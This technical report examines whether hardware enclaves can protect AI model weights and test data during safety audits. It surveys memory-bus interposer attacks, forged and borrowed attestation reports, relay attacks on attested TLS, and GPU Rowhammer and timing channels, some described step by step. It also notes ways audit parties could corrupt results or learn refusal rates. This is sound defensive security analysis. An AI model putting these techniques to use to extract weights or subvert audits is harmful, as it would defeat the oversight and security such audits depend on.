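The researchers started their own enclave and left chosen data in memory that would later become one of its page tables. When the TDX module tried to overwrite that data with empty entries, DDRop discarded the writes. In every attempt, the module then used the researchers' data as a page table, which let their enclave access any physical address.

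The attackers used this access to switch on debugging in a victim's enclave. The debug flag is in a record encrypted with the victim's key, which the attackers don't have, so anything they write there decrypts to random noise. But the flag is a single bit, so each attempt has a 50% chance of setting it correctly. If failed attempts do no lasting damage and attempts are independent, at least one of ten attempts would succeed more than 99.9% of the time.

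Once debugging is on, the host can use TDX's own debug commands to copy the enclave's memory unencrypted. It can then restore the original record, and the enclave keeps running with its attestation status unchanged. As with Mior, a host could let the real audit enclave pass attestation and wait until the weights were in memory before copying them.

The researchers also forged a launch measurement. They used an enclave of their own, which could contain any back door they wanted. The processor encrypts that enclave's records with its own key, so the researchers could write exact values and not just noise. They replaced the measurement with that of a trusted program, and the TDX module then put the false measurement into an otherwise valid attestation report.

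The damage an attacker can do depends partly on which of two integrity modes the server uses. The default, logical integrity, relies on ordinary memory encryption. In the stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, the processor adds an authentication code to each line of memory (Intel, 2026).

| What the attacker does with DDRop | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
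| Switches a victim's enclave into debug mode and reads its memory | Works, with a 50% chance per attempt | Blocked |
| Forges the launch measurement of the attacker's own enclave | Works | Works |

The authentication code depends on the key, so it blocks the debug attack. If the attackers write to the victim's record through their own enclave, the code won't match when the processor reads the record with the victim's key. But the code doesn't block the forged measurement, which involves only the attackers' own key and so has a valid code. It also doesn't stop DDRop from discarding writes, because it can't detect replay.

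Intel had recommended cryptographic integrity as additional protection against Battering RAM, and it is still worth requiring because it keeps the host from using DDRop to read the genuine audit enclave. It does not stop the host from using a fake enclave to obtain the key to the weights.

DDRop also works against SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX, but the case studies on the team's website both concern TDX.

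### What the attacks cost and who could use them

| Attack | Memory | Equipment | Access or time needed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membuster (2020) | DDR4 | $170,000 to buy, or from $6,500 a month | Interposer installed before start-up | Data from two SGX programs |
| BadRAM (2024) | DDR4 and DDR5 | About $10 | One visit, or none if the module is unlocked | Broken SEV-SNP attestation |
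| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Less than €50 | Limited access to the motherboard | Data from SGX enclaves; BadRAM's results on SEV-SNP again |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Less than $1,000 | Less than 45 minutes | SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Less than $1,000 | Estimates of 3 and 15 minutes | Intel certification key; signing keys from SEV-SNP |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 in parts | One visit of a few minutes | Full memory of a TDX enclave; forged measurement |

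The two estimates for TEE.fail come from Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) and the Ritual employee's post. The difference hardly matters to a developer, because 15 minutes is a normal length for a maintenance visit.

The attacker needs control of the host as well as physical access. TEE.fail needs a modified operating system to steer data onto the right channel, and DDRop needs the host to launch enclaves and issue commands at the right moments. A cloud company has both kinds of access, and so does an auditor who owns the server. A repair technician with no administrator account has only physical access, while a hacker who breaks in over the internet has only control of the host.

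DDRop makes it easier for two such people to work together. After a brief visit to install the device, the rest of the attack runs in software, so a technician could install the device and a hacker elsewhere could use it weeks later. TEE.fail, by contrast, requires the recording equipment to be connected while the attack runs.

Physical attacks on memory also tend to be easier than attacks on the processor itself. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) concludes that memory attacks generally require less of the attacker than fault injection, which means disturbing a chip to make it malfunction.

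De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways to get a device into a data centre. An insider, such as a technician, system administrator or contractor, could install it. Someone could plant it in the server or swap in a modified memory module before the server arrives. A government could also compel the operator to grant access.

Large cloud companies make the first of these difficult. The Ritual employee's post describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical security, and argues that an attack like TEE.fail would be hard to hide there. Someone would have to bring in the equipment, connect it to a running server and retrieve the data, and several people would probably know. This argument is good against TEE.fail but weaker against DDRop, which is smaller and stores no data for the attacker to retrieve later.

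Guards also can't stop a government with legal power over the cloud company. The post cites national security letters, which let the US government demand records and forbid the recipient to tell anyone. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. A demand for records is very different from an order to install an interposer, and a government that could give such an order might prefer to use the company's software instead. But a frontier model is valuable enough that a developer has to consider state attackers.

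An auditor who hosts the server could carry out the attack alone, because they have physical access and control the host. A burglar at the auditor's office could also install the $159 interposer, but would still need control of the host. If the server is in the developer's building, outsiders have little extra to gain from an interposer, because the developer already keeps the same weights on other machines there.

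### "Out of scope"

AMD declined to fix Battering RAM because it was outside the published threat model for SEV-SNP, and gave the same reason a month later for TEE.fail. Intel said that TEE.fail did not change its earlier statement that such attacks were out of scope. It listed fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as the affected platforms, which include every mainstream Xeon with TDX. Intel did not assign the attack a CVE number, the standard label for a publicly known security flaw.

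BadRAM is the exception, probably because an attacker could sometimes carry it out from software, and SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand software attacks. DDRop always needs a device on the bus, so it is also out of scope under the rules both companies applied in 2025.

Schneier rejects this answer, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Many customers do think they are buying that protection, but AMD didn't promise it, having ruled out these attacks five years before TEE.fail. Intel's customers have more reason to complain because its documents are inconsistent.

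TEE.fail advises users to make sure they trust their cloud provider. A developer who already trusted an auditor that much would have less need for an enclave.

The manufacturers' position also means that a developer has no safe firmware version to require against TEE.fail. A fully updated server with an interposer attached can still pass attestation. To rule out an interposer, the developer needs separate evidence about where the server is and who has been near it.

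## How can attestation be forged, borrowed or misdirected?

A developer deciding whether to send a server the key to a model's weights usually has only an attestation report as evidence. If an attacker gets a misleading report past the developer's checks, the developer sends the key to the wrong place, and the enclave's encryption and isolation no longer help.

Attackers can forge an attestation report with a stolen attestation key, which lets them sign any statement they like. They can also borrow a genuine report from another machine and present it as coming from their own. Or they can misdirect the developer's encrypted connection, so that the developer sees a genuine report from an enclave but the connection ends outside that enclave.

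An attacker who can forge attestation reports using a key from one broken chip can endanger secrets on sound ones. Verifiers normally check that a report comes from a genuine Intel or AMD chip, but not which one. Someone who extracts a key from a server at home can therefore impersonate a server in a guarded data centre. IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, describes how an attacker who controls the network and has the attestation key of any one machine in the world can redirect a connection meant for a cloud company to the compromised machine, even if all the company's own chips are secure.

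### From a stolen Intel key to a passing report

For both SGX and TDX, Intel's quoting enclave signs reports with an attestation key. A second SGX enclave checks that the request to certify this key comes from Intel's quoting enclave, then signs the key with the provisioning certification key. A remote verifier can't repeat that check and can only follow the signatures back to Intel's root certificate.

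In the TEE.fail attack, Chuang and colleagues read the certification key off the memory bus, so they no longer needed either enclave. They created an attestation key, signed it with the stolen key, and used it to produce validly signed reports containing whatever measurements they chose. Intel derives the certification key partly from the server's patch level. The server was fully updated, so the forged reports also received the top rating, "UpToDate".

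According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, the computer presenting such a report doesn't even need an Intel processor.

TDX has this weakness because it relies on the same two SGX enclaves to sign its reports. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) also describes this signing chain. A developer who uses only TDX therefore still depends on SGX to keep the certification key secret.

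Inspecting the signing enclaves' code doesn't stop attackers from extracting their keys. In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security company CENSUS rebuilt the quoting enclave from Intel's published source code and got the same hash as Intel's version, so outsiders can confirm what that enclave does. But TEE.fail worked on unmodified Intel enclaves, because the key leaked through the memory encryption.

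Chuang and colleagues tested the consequences on BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum blockchain system that uses TDX to keep its operators from seeing users' transactions early. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of users undetected.

Attackers can also make genuine hardware sign a false measurement, as Mior does on AMD chips and DDRop does on Intel's. This requires control of the machine that produces the report, whereas a stolen key can be used anywhere for as long as verifiers accept it.

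### The root secret of AMD's Milan chips

AMD designed SEV-SNP so that a key stolen from old firmware would be useless against updated servers. Each chip has a root secret fused into its silicon. When the chip starts, it applies a one-way hash function H to the secret repeatedly, and the number of repetitions depends on the firmware version. In simplified form, the value for version v is

S<sub>v</sub> = H<sup>255−v</sup>(root secret)

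where v runs from 0 to 255. Newer firmware gets a value that has gone through fewer hashes. It can calculate the values for older versions by hashing further, but old firmware can't reverse the hash to find a newer one. The chip derives its attestation key from these values, so an attacker who breaks version 3 should not be able to sign as version 4.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published by Shen and Qin in May 2026, describes a two-stage attack that uses only software to steal the root secret from EPYC Milan, the first generation of chips with SEV-SNP. Researchers had already extracted the secret in 2021 by disturbing the chip's voltage, which required physical access.

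The first stage runs the attacker's code on the security processor. Milan checks AMD's signature on the firmware before decrypting it, so someone who tampers with the decryption key can change the decrypted code without invalidating the signature. AMD had disclosed this flaw in 2021 and responded by raising the firmware's version number. Milan can still load the old firmware, but code running on it gets only the value tied to the old version, and verifiers can reject reports signed with the key derived from that value.

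The second stage gets around that restriction. AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that hold the root secret, but not from writing to them. Shen and Qin found two ways to exploit this. They could make the chip accept their own signing key in place of AMD's, then load firmware labelled version 255. By the formula above, that version receives the root secret unhashed.

They could also recover the secret one bit at a time. A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but not back. They set a bit to 1, restarted the server and checked whether its attestation key had changed. If it had, the bit used to be 0. Repeating this for all 256 bits reveals the original secret.

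The attacker needs administrator rights on the host and a way to rewrite the server's stored firmware, which can be done through the server's remote management controller. A cloud company or an auditor with its own server has both, and neither has to open the server's case. The attack is therefore within the threat model AMD says SEV-SNP covers.

A firmware update doesn't fix an affected chip. AMD can't change the start-up code built into the silicon, and Milan chips have no way to block old firmware. More importantly, AMD can't replace the root secret. An update makes the chip derive a new key from the same secret, and an attacker who has stolen the secret can derive that key too, even for firmware AMD hasn't released yet. A developer who requires the latest version will still accept a forged attestation report, because the attacker can put any version number in it.

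AMD replied on 29 April that no action was necessary because the theft depends on the first stage, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed. This is a poor answer because AMD dealt with the earlier flaw by relying on versioned keys, which the second stage defeats.

Shen and Qin demonstrated the theft only on Milan chips. Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips also check the firmware after decrypting it, which blocks the first stage of the attack. Each Milan chip has its own root secret, so stealing one doesn't reveal the others. But one stolen secret is enough to forge attestation if the developer accepts any Milan chip. AMD certifies each processor family under a different key, so a developer can refuse all Milan chips.

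### How long vulnerable machines stay trusted

Even when a manufacturer can fix a flaw, its attestation service may keep accepting unpatched machines. According to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, the 2022 research project SGX.Fail found that vulnerable Intel platforms kept their trusted status for months after researchers had disclosed the flaws.

Intel has a plausible reason to wait before downgrading unpatched machines. Server makers need time to distribute updates, and an immediate downgrade would cause many honest customers to fail attestation before they could get the fix. But a developer who relies on Intel's rating could send the key to the weights to a machine with a publicly known vulnerability. The developer could avoid this by setting a stricter minimum version than Intel's. CENSUS likewise advises customers to check the measurements and other fields themselves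 instead of relying only on an attestation service's result.

A stricter minimum version doesn't help against TEE.fail, because Intel has no patch for it. Intel could revoke a stolen key, but it would first have to learn of the theft, and a thief who forges only a few reports might go undetected.

### How a GPU's report can come from another computer

A server for testing a large model needs two attestations, one for the virtual machine on its main processor and one for its GPU. Intel describes these as independent enclaves that customers normally have to verify through two separate services.

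Nvidia's report covers the GPU's firmware and settings but doesn't identify the virtual machine using the GPU. Software in the virtual machine has to make that connection by requesting a report from the attached GPU and passing it to the customer.

A test CENSUS ran on Google's cloud in April 2025 shows how this works. The TDX report contained a hash of the server's TLS certificate. The client checked the report, connected to the server that had that certificate, and received the GPU's report through the same connection. If the TDX report is genuine and the measured software is trustworthy, the client has good reason to believe that the GPU is attached to that server. CENSUS also points out that the GPU's report doesn't show whether the driver in the virtual machine is trustworthy, so the processor's attestation has to cover the driver.

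Chuang and colleagues first forged the processor's TDX report, so the client accepted their software as approved and running in an enclave. They then obtained a genuine report from a GPU in another computer and presented it as their own. Both reports passed the client's checks, and the client could not detect that they came from different machines.

They did this with two applications built on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running software in TDX. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no enclave protection. Rezabek and colleagues call this a proxy attack, in which someone combines valid reports from several machines to describe a machine that doesn't exist.

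Intel and Nvidia now offer a combined service that checks both reports, although it didn't work on Google's cloud when CENSUS tried it. Checking the reports together doesn't by itself show that the two chips are in the same server.

*TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026) proposes a stricter standard for TDX machines with Nvidia GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A verifier would have to confirm that the virtual machine and its GPUs are cryptographically bound together before anyone releases a key to them. The proposal was still a draft in May 2026. There seems to be no public evidence that any newer Nvidia hardware or firmware puts the virtual machine's identity into the GPU's report.

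### When the encrypted connection ends somewhere else

A genuine report from the right enclave is not enough if the developer's connection goes to another computer. Attested TLS is supposed to prevent this by adding attestation to an ordinary TLS connection. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), which introduced an early version of attested TLS for SGX, already warned that a compromised server could claim properties that belonged to another machine.

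Recent work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden shows that common versions of attested TLS don't fully prevent misdirection. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) reports "diversion attacks" on protocols in which the server sends attestation evidence in place of its ordinary TLS certificate. The client learns which software the server runs but not which server it is, so an attacker can divert the connection to an enclave running identical software on a machine they have already compromised.

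A second study, by Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet, concerns relay attacks. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test seven ways of tying a report to a TLS connection. The methods put different values into the report's custom data:

- a random number from the client, either the one TLS already uses or a separate one for attestation
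- a value that TLS derives early in the handshake
- the server's public key
- combinations of these

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that all seven values failed to stop relay attacks because none of them depends on the secret the two ends of the connection share.

A TLS server signs the handshake with a private key to prove its identity, and uses a separate one-time value to agree on an encryption key with the client. A typical attested TLS report covers the signing key but not the one-time value. An attacker who has stolen the enclave's private key can sit between the client and the enclave and forward the client's random number to the enclave, which returns a genuine report containing that number and the enclave's public key. The attacker then uses the stolen key to sign a handshake containing their own one-time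 value. The client's checks all pass, and the client encrypts its data with a key it shares with the attacker.

The attacker has to steal that private key, which is a big condition. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, who develop Cocos AI, admit the flaw in their response, *TLS and TEEs*, but stress that their protocol is secure if the key never leaves the enclave. Cocos AI, which lets several parties run computations on their combined data, also creates a new key for every connection, so an attacker would have to extract each key while the client waited. Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or attestation in general.

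Both responses are fair, but TDXdown and TEE.fail showed that keys do leak from enclaves. An attacker who can predict a key might not need to steal it. Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 chips, CVE-2025-62626, in which a random-number instruction could return poor values while signalling success.

The relay flaw, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues compare this with 5.9 for Fabricked and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. The scores are a poor guide here because Fabricked gives a host access to all of an enclave's memory, while the relay works only for an attacker who already has a private key from inside the enclave.

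Some related bugs are worse, such as one that Cocos AI disclosed in August 2026 and rated 9.1. Its software could accept an AMD report whose custom data was empty. Such a report isn't tied to any connection, so an attacker may be able to reuse it without stealing a key.

| Product | What its maker did | Position in September 2026, according to Sardar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Acknowledged the relay flaw in February and published a repair plan; issued advisories in March and August | Not among the products still listed as vulnerable |
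| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Issued an advisory on relays in July | Still vulnerable |
| Meta's Private Processing, used for WhatsApp | Changed what goes into the report; no public reply to the researchers is apparent | Still vulnerable |
| Privasys | Acknowledged the flaw in July | Moved to attestation after the handshake |
| Test version from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group | Declared it vulnerable in July | Withdrawn |

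Meta's system originally put only the client's TLS random number into the report. Its updated design uses a separate random number and the server's public key, which is one of the other six combinations that failed. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the original system but didn't find the relay attack. According to *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026), that review didn't use formal methods such as ProVerif.

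Sardar and colleagues recommend setting up the TLS connection first and attesting afterwards. The enclave can then put a value derived from the connection's shared secret into the report. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the client and the enclave, with different secrets, so the enclave's report won't match the client's connection. With this order, the two sides could exchange data before attestation finishes, but this hardly matters in an audit because the developer can wait for the report before sending the key.

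*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TLSLatch, a system that ties an attestation report to a TLS connection without rewriting existing programs. TLSLatch puts a hash of the server's public one-time value into the report. An attacker who steals the signing key still can't reuse a report from one connection on another that uses a different value. Sardar and colleagues maintain that a secure method needs a shared secret, but TLSLatch uses only public data and relies on software in the enclave to attest only values that belong to a connection ending there.

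### What happens to the weights' key

ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, advises customers to tie the decryption of sensitive data cryptographically to attestation. In an audit, a developer follows this advice by releasing the key to the weights only after the server passes an attestation check. This is better than sending the key to an unverified server, but if the check wrongly accepts a server, the developer can lose the weights in a single message.

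| Failure | What the attacker needs first | Where the key to the weights goes |
|---|---|---|
| Forged processor report | The attestation key of any chip the developer would accept | Any computer the attacker chooses |
| Borrowed GPU report | Control of the software on the processor side, for example through a forged processor report | The attacker's software, which can load the weights onto an unprotected GPU |
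| Misdirected connection | The enclave's private signing key, or a verifier with a bug | The attacker's end of the connection |

The host usually has the encrypted weights file already, so an attacker who controls it needs only the key to steal the weights. After getting the key, the attacker could pass it to the real audit enclave and let the tests run normally. The auditor would get correct results, and the developer's records would contain a valid attestation.

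The developer could guard against forgery by accepting reports only from the specific chip in the audit server, so an outsider with a key from another chip would fail. This works less well if the auditor owns the server, because the auditor can try to extract the key from that chip. It also doesn't stop a relay, in which the report comes from the audit server itself. To stop a relay, the developer has to tie the report to the connection. But someone with a stolen attestation key can forge a report that contains the right connection data, so a developer worried about both attacks needs both checks.

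The auditor's test questions face the same risks when the developer owns and hosts the server. The developer can extract the server's attestation key as easily as an auditor could, so the auditor gains little by insisting on a particular chip.

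## How secure are GPU enclaves?

Large models run on GPUs, so an audit enclave has to protect the GPU as well as the main processor. Nvidia has sold GPUs with a confidential mode since the H100 in 2023. No published attack appears to have read a model's weights directly from a GPU in that mode. But the GPU receives the weights from a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, so an attacker who breaks that virtual machine can get the weights without breaking the GPU.

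### How a GPU joins the enclave

Nvidia has published few details of how confidential mode works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together much of the H100's design from its drivers, Nvidia's patents and their own experiments.

The GPU contains several small processors that control how it starts. The first checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware of the second, which manages the GPU's resources. A third, called SEC2, then appears to set up the protected memory and sign attestation reports. On some boards, a separate security chip checks the first processor's firmware before any of this happens. The signatures show that Nvidia wrote the firmware but not that it is up to date, so the attestation report also identifies the firmware version.

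Next, the Nvidia driver inside the confidential virtual machine and the GPU establish a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the virtual machine encrypts data with one of these keys and puts it in a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary memory that the host can also read. The GPU copies the data over the PCIe connection, which links it to the rest of the server, and decrypts it.

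Encryption on the PCIe connection is better than what protects main memory on the same server. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) explains that each message uses a new counter value and carries a tag that reveals tampering. The same data therefore looks different each time it is encrypted, and the GPU rejects an old message if the host resends it. TEE.fail and DDRop worked because main memory on current servers lacks these two properties, so neither method should work on the PCIe connection.

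The GPU also has a firewall. Normally, a server's administrator can read and change a GPU's memory and control registers from the host. In confidential mode, the firewall blocks the host from the protected memory and nearly all the registers. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the H100's entire register space. Turning on confidential mode cut the share of addresses that returned data from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 addresses. Nvidia hasn't documented what most of these contain, so outsiders can't confirm that they are harmless.

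A separate developer mode keeps the encryption but turns the GPU's performance counters back on, which could reveal something about what a program is doing. A model owner should refuse to release the key to a GPU in this mode. The virtual machine can check the mode, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), a study from Phala, the company behind dstack.

### Where the weights are unencrypted

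The weights are stored in an encrypted file, and the GPU doesn't have the key to it. To load them into the GPU's memory, the virtual machine has to decrypt them with the developer's key and encrypt them again with a key it shares with the GPU. The whole model therefore passes through the virtual machine in readable form.

| Where the weights are | Encrypted? | What keeps the host out |
|---|---|---|
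| File on disk | Yes | The developer's key |
| Main processor's caches | No | The processor's access checks |
| Virtual machine's private memory | Yes, but readable to software inside the virtual machine | Memory encryption and access checks |
| Bounce buffer and PCIe connection | Yes | Keys shared by the virtual machine and the GPU |
| GPU memory | No on the H100; sources disagree about Blackwell | The GPU's firewall |
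| Links between GPUs, if weights cross them | No on the H100; yes on Blackwell | On the H100, one customer gets all the linked GPUs |

Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a model of about 120 billion parameters onto a Blackwell B300 with the standard software, and 8.4 seconds with a loader they wrote for confidential mode. The weights stay in the virtual machine longer if its software keeps a copy.

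It is unclear whether Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the B100 does, but its researchers couldn't find one available in confidential mode to test. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, also describe the weights as encrypted in Blackwell memory, but they assumed this and measured only speed. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that memory is unencrypted in both Blackwell and the H100's generation, and argues that encrypting it would slow every access too much. Yin and Wang agree that the memory is unencrypted. Their B300 ran matrix multiplications at 99.8% of its normal speed, which is consistent with unencrypted memory but doesn't prove it. Given this uncertainty, a model owner should assume that the weights are readable.

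Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 and B200 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is inside the same package as the GPU, so there is no slot for an interposer. An attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside, which Gu and colleagues say would probably destroy the chip.

The RTX Pro 6000, a Blackwell card that Yin and Wang also ran in confidential mode, instead has its GDDR7 memory in separate chips on the circuit board. If the data really is unencrypted, someone could in principle tap the wires between those chips and the GPU. Recording signals that fast would be difficult, and nobody seems to have published such an attack. Still, a GPU with HBM is the safer choice for an audit.

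### Links between several GPUs

The largest models need several GPUs, which exchange data over Nvidia's NVLink connections. On the H100, confidential mode at first supported only one GPU per virtual machine. A later mode, Protected PCIe, supports several but leaves the NVLink traffic unencrypted to preserve speed. Instead, it gives one customer all the linked GPUs, which keeps other customers off the links but doesn't stop someone with physical access from tapping them.

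Blackwell encrypts NVLink. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, this reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by about 10 to 18%.

Someone tapping an unencrypted link during inference would mostly see activations, because each GPU normally keeps its own share of the weights. Fine-tuning also sends gradients over the links and, in some setups, the weights themselves. There is therefore more reason to use Blackwell for audits that include fine-tuning.

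On a B300 server, the host can divide eight linked GPUs among several customers using a program called Fabric Manager, which sets the routes through the switches. Yin and Wang point out that attestation doesn't cover this program, its configuration or the routes. Researchers exploited a similar gap on AMD processors, where the host could redirect traffic inside the chip. NVLink encryption should limit what a host could learn by misdirecting traffic, and nobody seems to have demonstrated such an attack on Nvidia's switches.

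### What an attacker gets from a broken virtual machine

The GPU can't protect a model by itself. In Nvidia's own design paper, Nertney lists a processor with a confidential virtual machine as a requirement. In an independent analysis, Gu and colleagues write that the virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before they go to the GPU, and has full privileges to configure the GPU. They conclude that breaking the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

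An attacker using Mior or DDRop could read the weights while they load. After loading, an attacker could still read the virtual machine's memory, which contains the keys shared with the GPU and possibly the key to the weights file. With the shared keys, the attacker should be able to decrypt a recording of the bounce buffer made during loading. An attacker who can also change the virtual machine's memory could make its driver request the weights from the GPU, which could not distinguish this from a legitimate request.

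A narrower leak might be enough. Asad and Grunseid found that the virtual machine encrypts GPU traffic with OpenSSL on the main processor, so the keys probably pass through that processor's registers repeatedly during loading. Skyfall leaks the contents of such registers on AMD processors. Nobody has shown that it can recover the GPU's keys, but a host that recovered them could decrypt traffic it had already recorded.

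Intel, AMD and Nvidia are working on a replacement for the bounce buffer, known as trusted I/O, which would let the GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly. Linux gained initial support in February 2026, but release notes for Nvidia's driver still listed only the bounce buffer for the H100's generation and Blackwell. Trusted I/O should make transfers faster and leave fewer places for mistakes. Security would still depend on the virtual machine, which would load the weights and control the GPU.

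Some configurations let an enclave be breached without any attack on the hardware. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a command line inside the virtual machines they manage. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) warn in *ENCLAVEX* that this includes confidential virtual machines. The image in the Gemini pilot had remote login disabled, and an audit enclave should likewise have no management software that accepts commands from outside.

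### Two independent reviews

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University presented their analysis at the machine-learning conference MLSys in 2026. They tested one H100 attached to an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine and identified six data paths between the two.

Researchers concluded that the GPU enclave design secures bulk data "but not always the context around it". For example, the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU, but the host can read the queue information that accompanies them. The host can sometimes work out a command's type from this information, and it might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands by changing the queue's pointers. It can also distinguish large transfers from small ones by their timing.

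Commands to erase GPU memory have a similar weakness. The driver signs them, so the host can't change them, but nothing protects the signal that the erasure has finished. This could matter after an audit that includes fine-tuning, because the enclave has to destroy the second set of weights. If a host faked the signal, the driver might treat the memory as clean before it was. Resetting the GPU should solve this, because after a reset the GPU blocks access to its memory until it has erased everything.

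None of these findings exposed weights or prompts, but the researchers couldn't fully examine the path the weights take because the part of Nvidia's CUDA software that handles it is closed-source. They could only reason about what that software should encrypt.

The speed tests fill part of this gap. While copying 8.25 gibibytes from the GPU, Asad and Grunseid saw 8.44 gibibytes pass through OpenSSL's decryption code. When Yin and Wang disabled the processor's instructions for AES encryption, transfers in both directions slowed from 40.4 to 5.5 gigabytes per second. So Nvidia's software does encrypt bulk data, but these tests can't show whether it generates and stores its keys safely.

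When CENSUS reviewed Intel TDX with an H100 on Google's cloud, attestation of both chips worked as expected, but CENSUS was less satisfied with how much customers have to take on trust. It could reproduce the measurement of the virtual machine's start-up firmware with a Google tool, but Google hadn't published all of the source code, so customers couldn't tell from a matching measurement what the firmware does. Customers also rely on services that Intel and Nvidia run. CENSUS also reported that keys stored inside the virtual machine couldn't be revoked.

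Neither review found a way to steal a model, which is mildly reassuring. But researchers have studied Intel's and AMD's enclaves for years, with much better access to documentation than they have for Nvidia's. The list of known flaws in Nvidia's version may be short partly because outsiders can inspect so little of it.

### Rowhammer on GPUs

Memory chips store each bit as a tiny electric charge. Reading one row of cells many times in quick succession can drain charge from neighbouring rows and flip their bits. Researchers first used this attack, called Rowhammer, against ordinary computer memory more than a decade ago.

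*GPUHammer* (2025) showed the first Rowhammer bit flips on an Nvidia GPU, the A6000 workstation card, but produced only eight. *GPUBreach* (2026) used such flips to corrupt the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory a program may use. The attacker's program could then read and change all of the GPU's memory. The attack worked with error correction turned off, and Nvidia recommended turning it on as a defence.

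In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) defeated error correction by producing up to 23,500 times as many bit flips per gigabyte as GPUHammer. Error correction on these cards can repair one flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two, but three can go unnoticed. On an A6000 with error correction on, the researchers found a usable triple flip and took over the host computer. Even a double flip could be enough on some systems, because the card kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting the error. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

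| Work | Cards with flipped bits | Cards without |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | A100, RTX 3080 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | None reported |
| GPUThor | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | A10, A30, L4, L40, RTX 4090 and others |

All four affected cards use GDDR6 memory and belong to the generation before the H100. The A100 and A30 use HBM, as the H100 does, and neither had any bit flips. None of these results involves an H100 or a GPU in confidential mode, but according to *GPUBreach*, Nvidia's security notice suggests that the H100's generation and Blackwell may be affected.

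A Rowhammer attacker has to run a program on the GPU, which the auditor and the developer can do but the host can't in confidential mode. An auditor might use Rowhammer to escape the limits on what the test code may read or export, and a developer might use it to corrupt the auditor's results. Hammering requires a specially written GPU program, so restricting hidden code to approved arithmetic functions would probably block it. An audit that allows custom GPU code would need a more careful review.

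### Timing another GPU

*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack that uses one GPU to infer what a language model is doing on another GPU in the same server. The attacker needs no special privileges and only measures how long the first GPU takes to read its own data from main memory. These reads slow down when the other GPU is writing to many different pages.

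The length of each slowdown indicates the length of the model's answer, and Song and colleagues' estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths. If a model's refusals were shorter than its answers, the researchers could also tell the two apart with up to 95.5% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. In a safety audit, this could reveal how often a model had answered dangerous questions. Two cooperating programs could use the slowdowns to send data at 20 bits per second, enough to move a 256-bit key in about 13 seconds.

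The attack has major limitations. It failed on about a third of new runs, and it needs a model that constantly moves data into main memory. A common production set-up with short bursts of traffic didn't leak enough information to be useful. The researchers used RTX cards and report no test in confidential mode. Encryption doesn't hide when data moves, so a version of the attack may well work in that mode, but confidential mode also changes how the GPU transfers data.

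The evidence against GPU enclaves therefore varies in how directly it applies.

| Weakness | Where researchers showed it | Shown in GPU confidential mode? | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable queue information and transfer timing | H100 | Yes | The GPU's activity, but not the weights |
| Attestation report borrowed from another machine's GPU | TEE.fail's tests | Yes | Anything sent to the false enclave |
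| Broken confidential virtual machine | Intel and AMD processors | No, but it follows from the design | All the weights |
| Rowhammer | Workstation cards with GDDR6 | No | GPU memory, to code already running on the GPU |
| Timing from another GPU | RTX cards | No | Answer lengths and refusals |

None of these works tested the security of Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation.

### How much speed confidential mode costs

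Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's calculations. The overall slowdown comes from communication, so it depends heavily on the software and on how often the CPU and the GPU exchange messages.

| Hardware and task | Loss of speed | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| One B200, inference with adapted software | Usually under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
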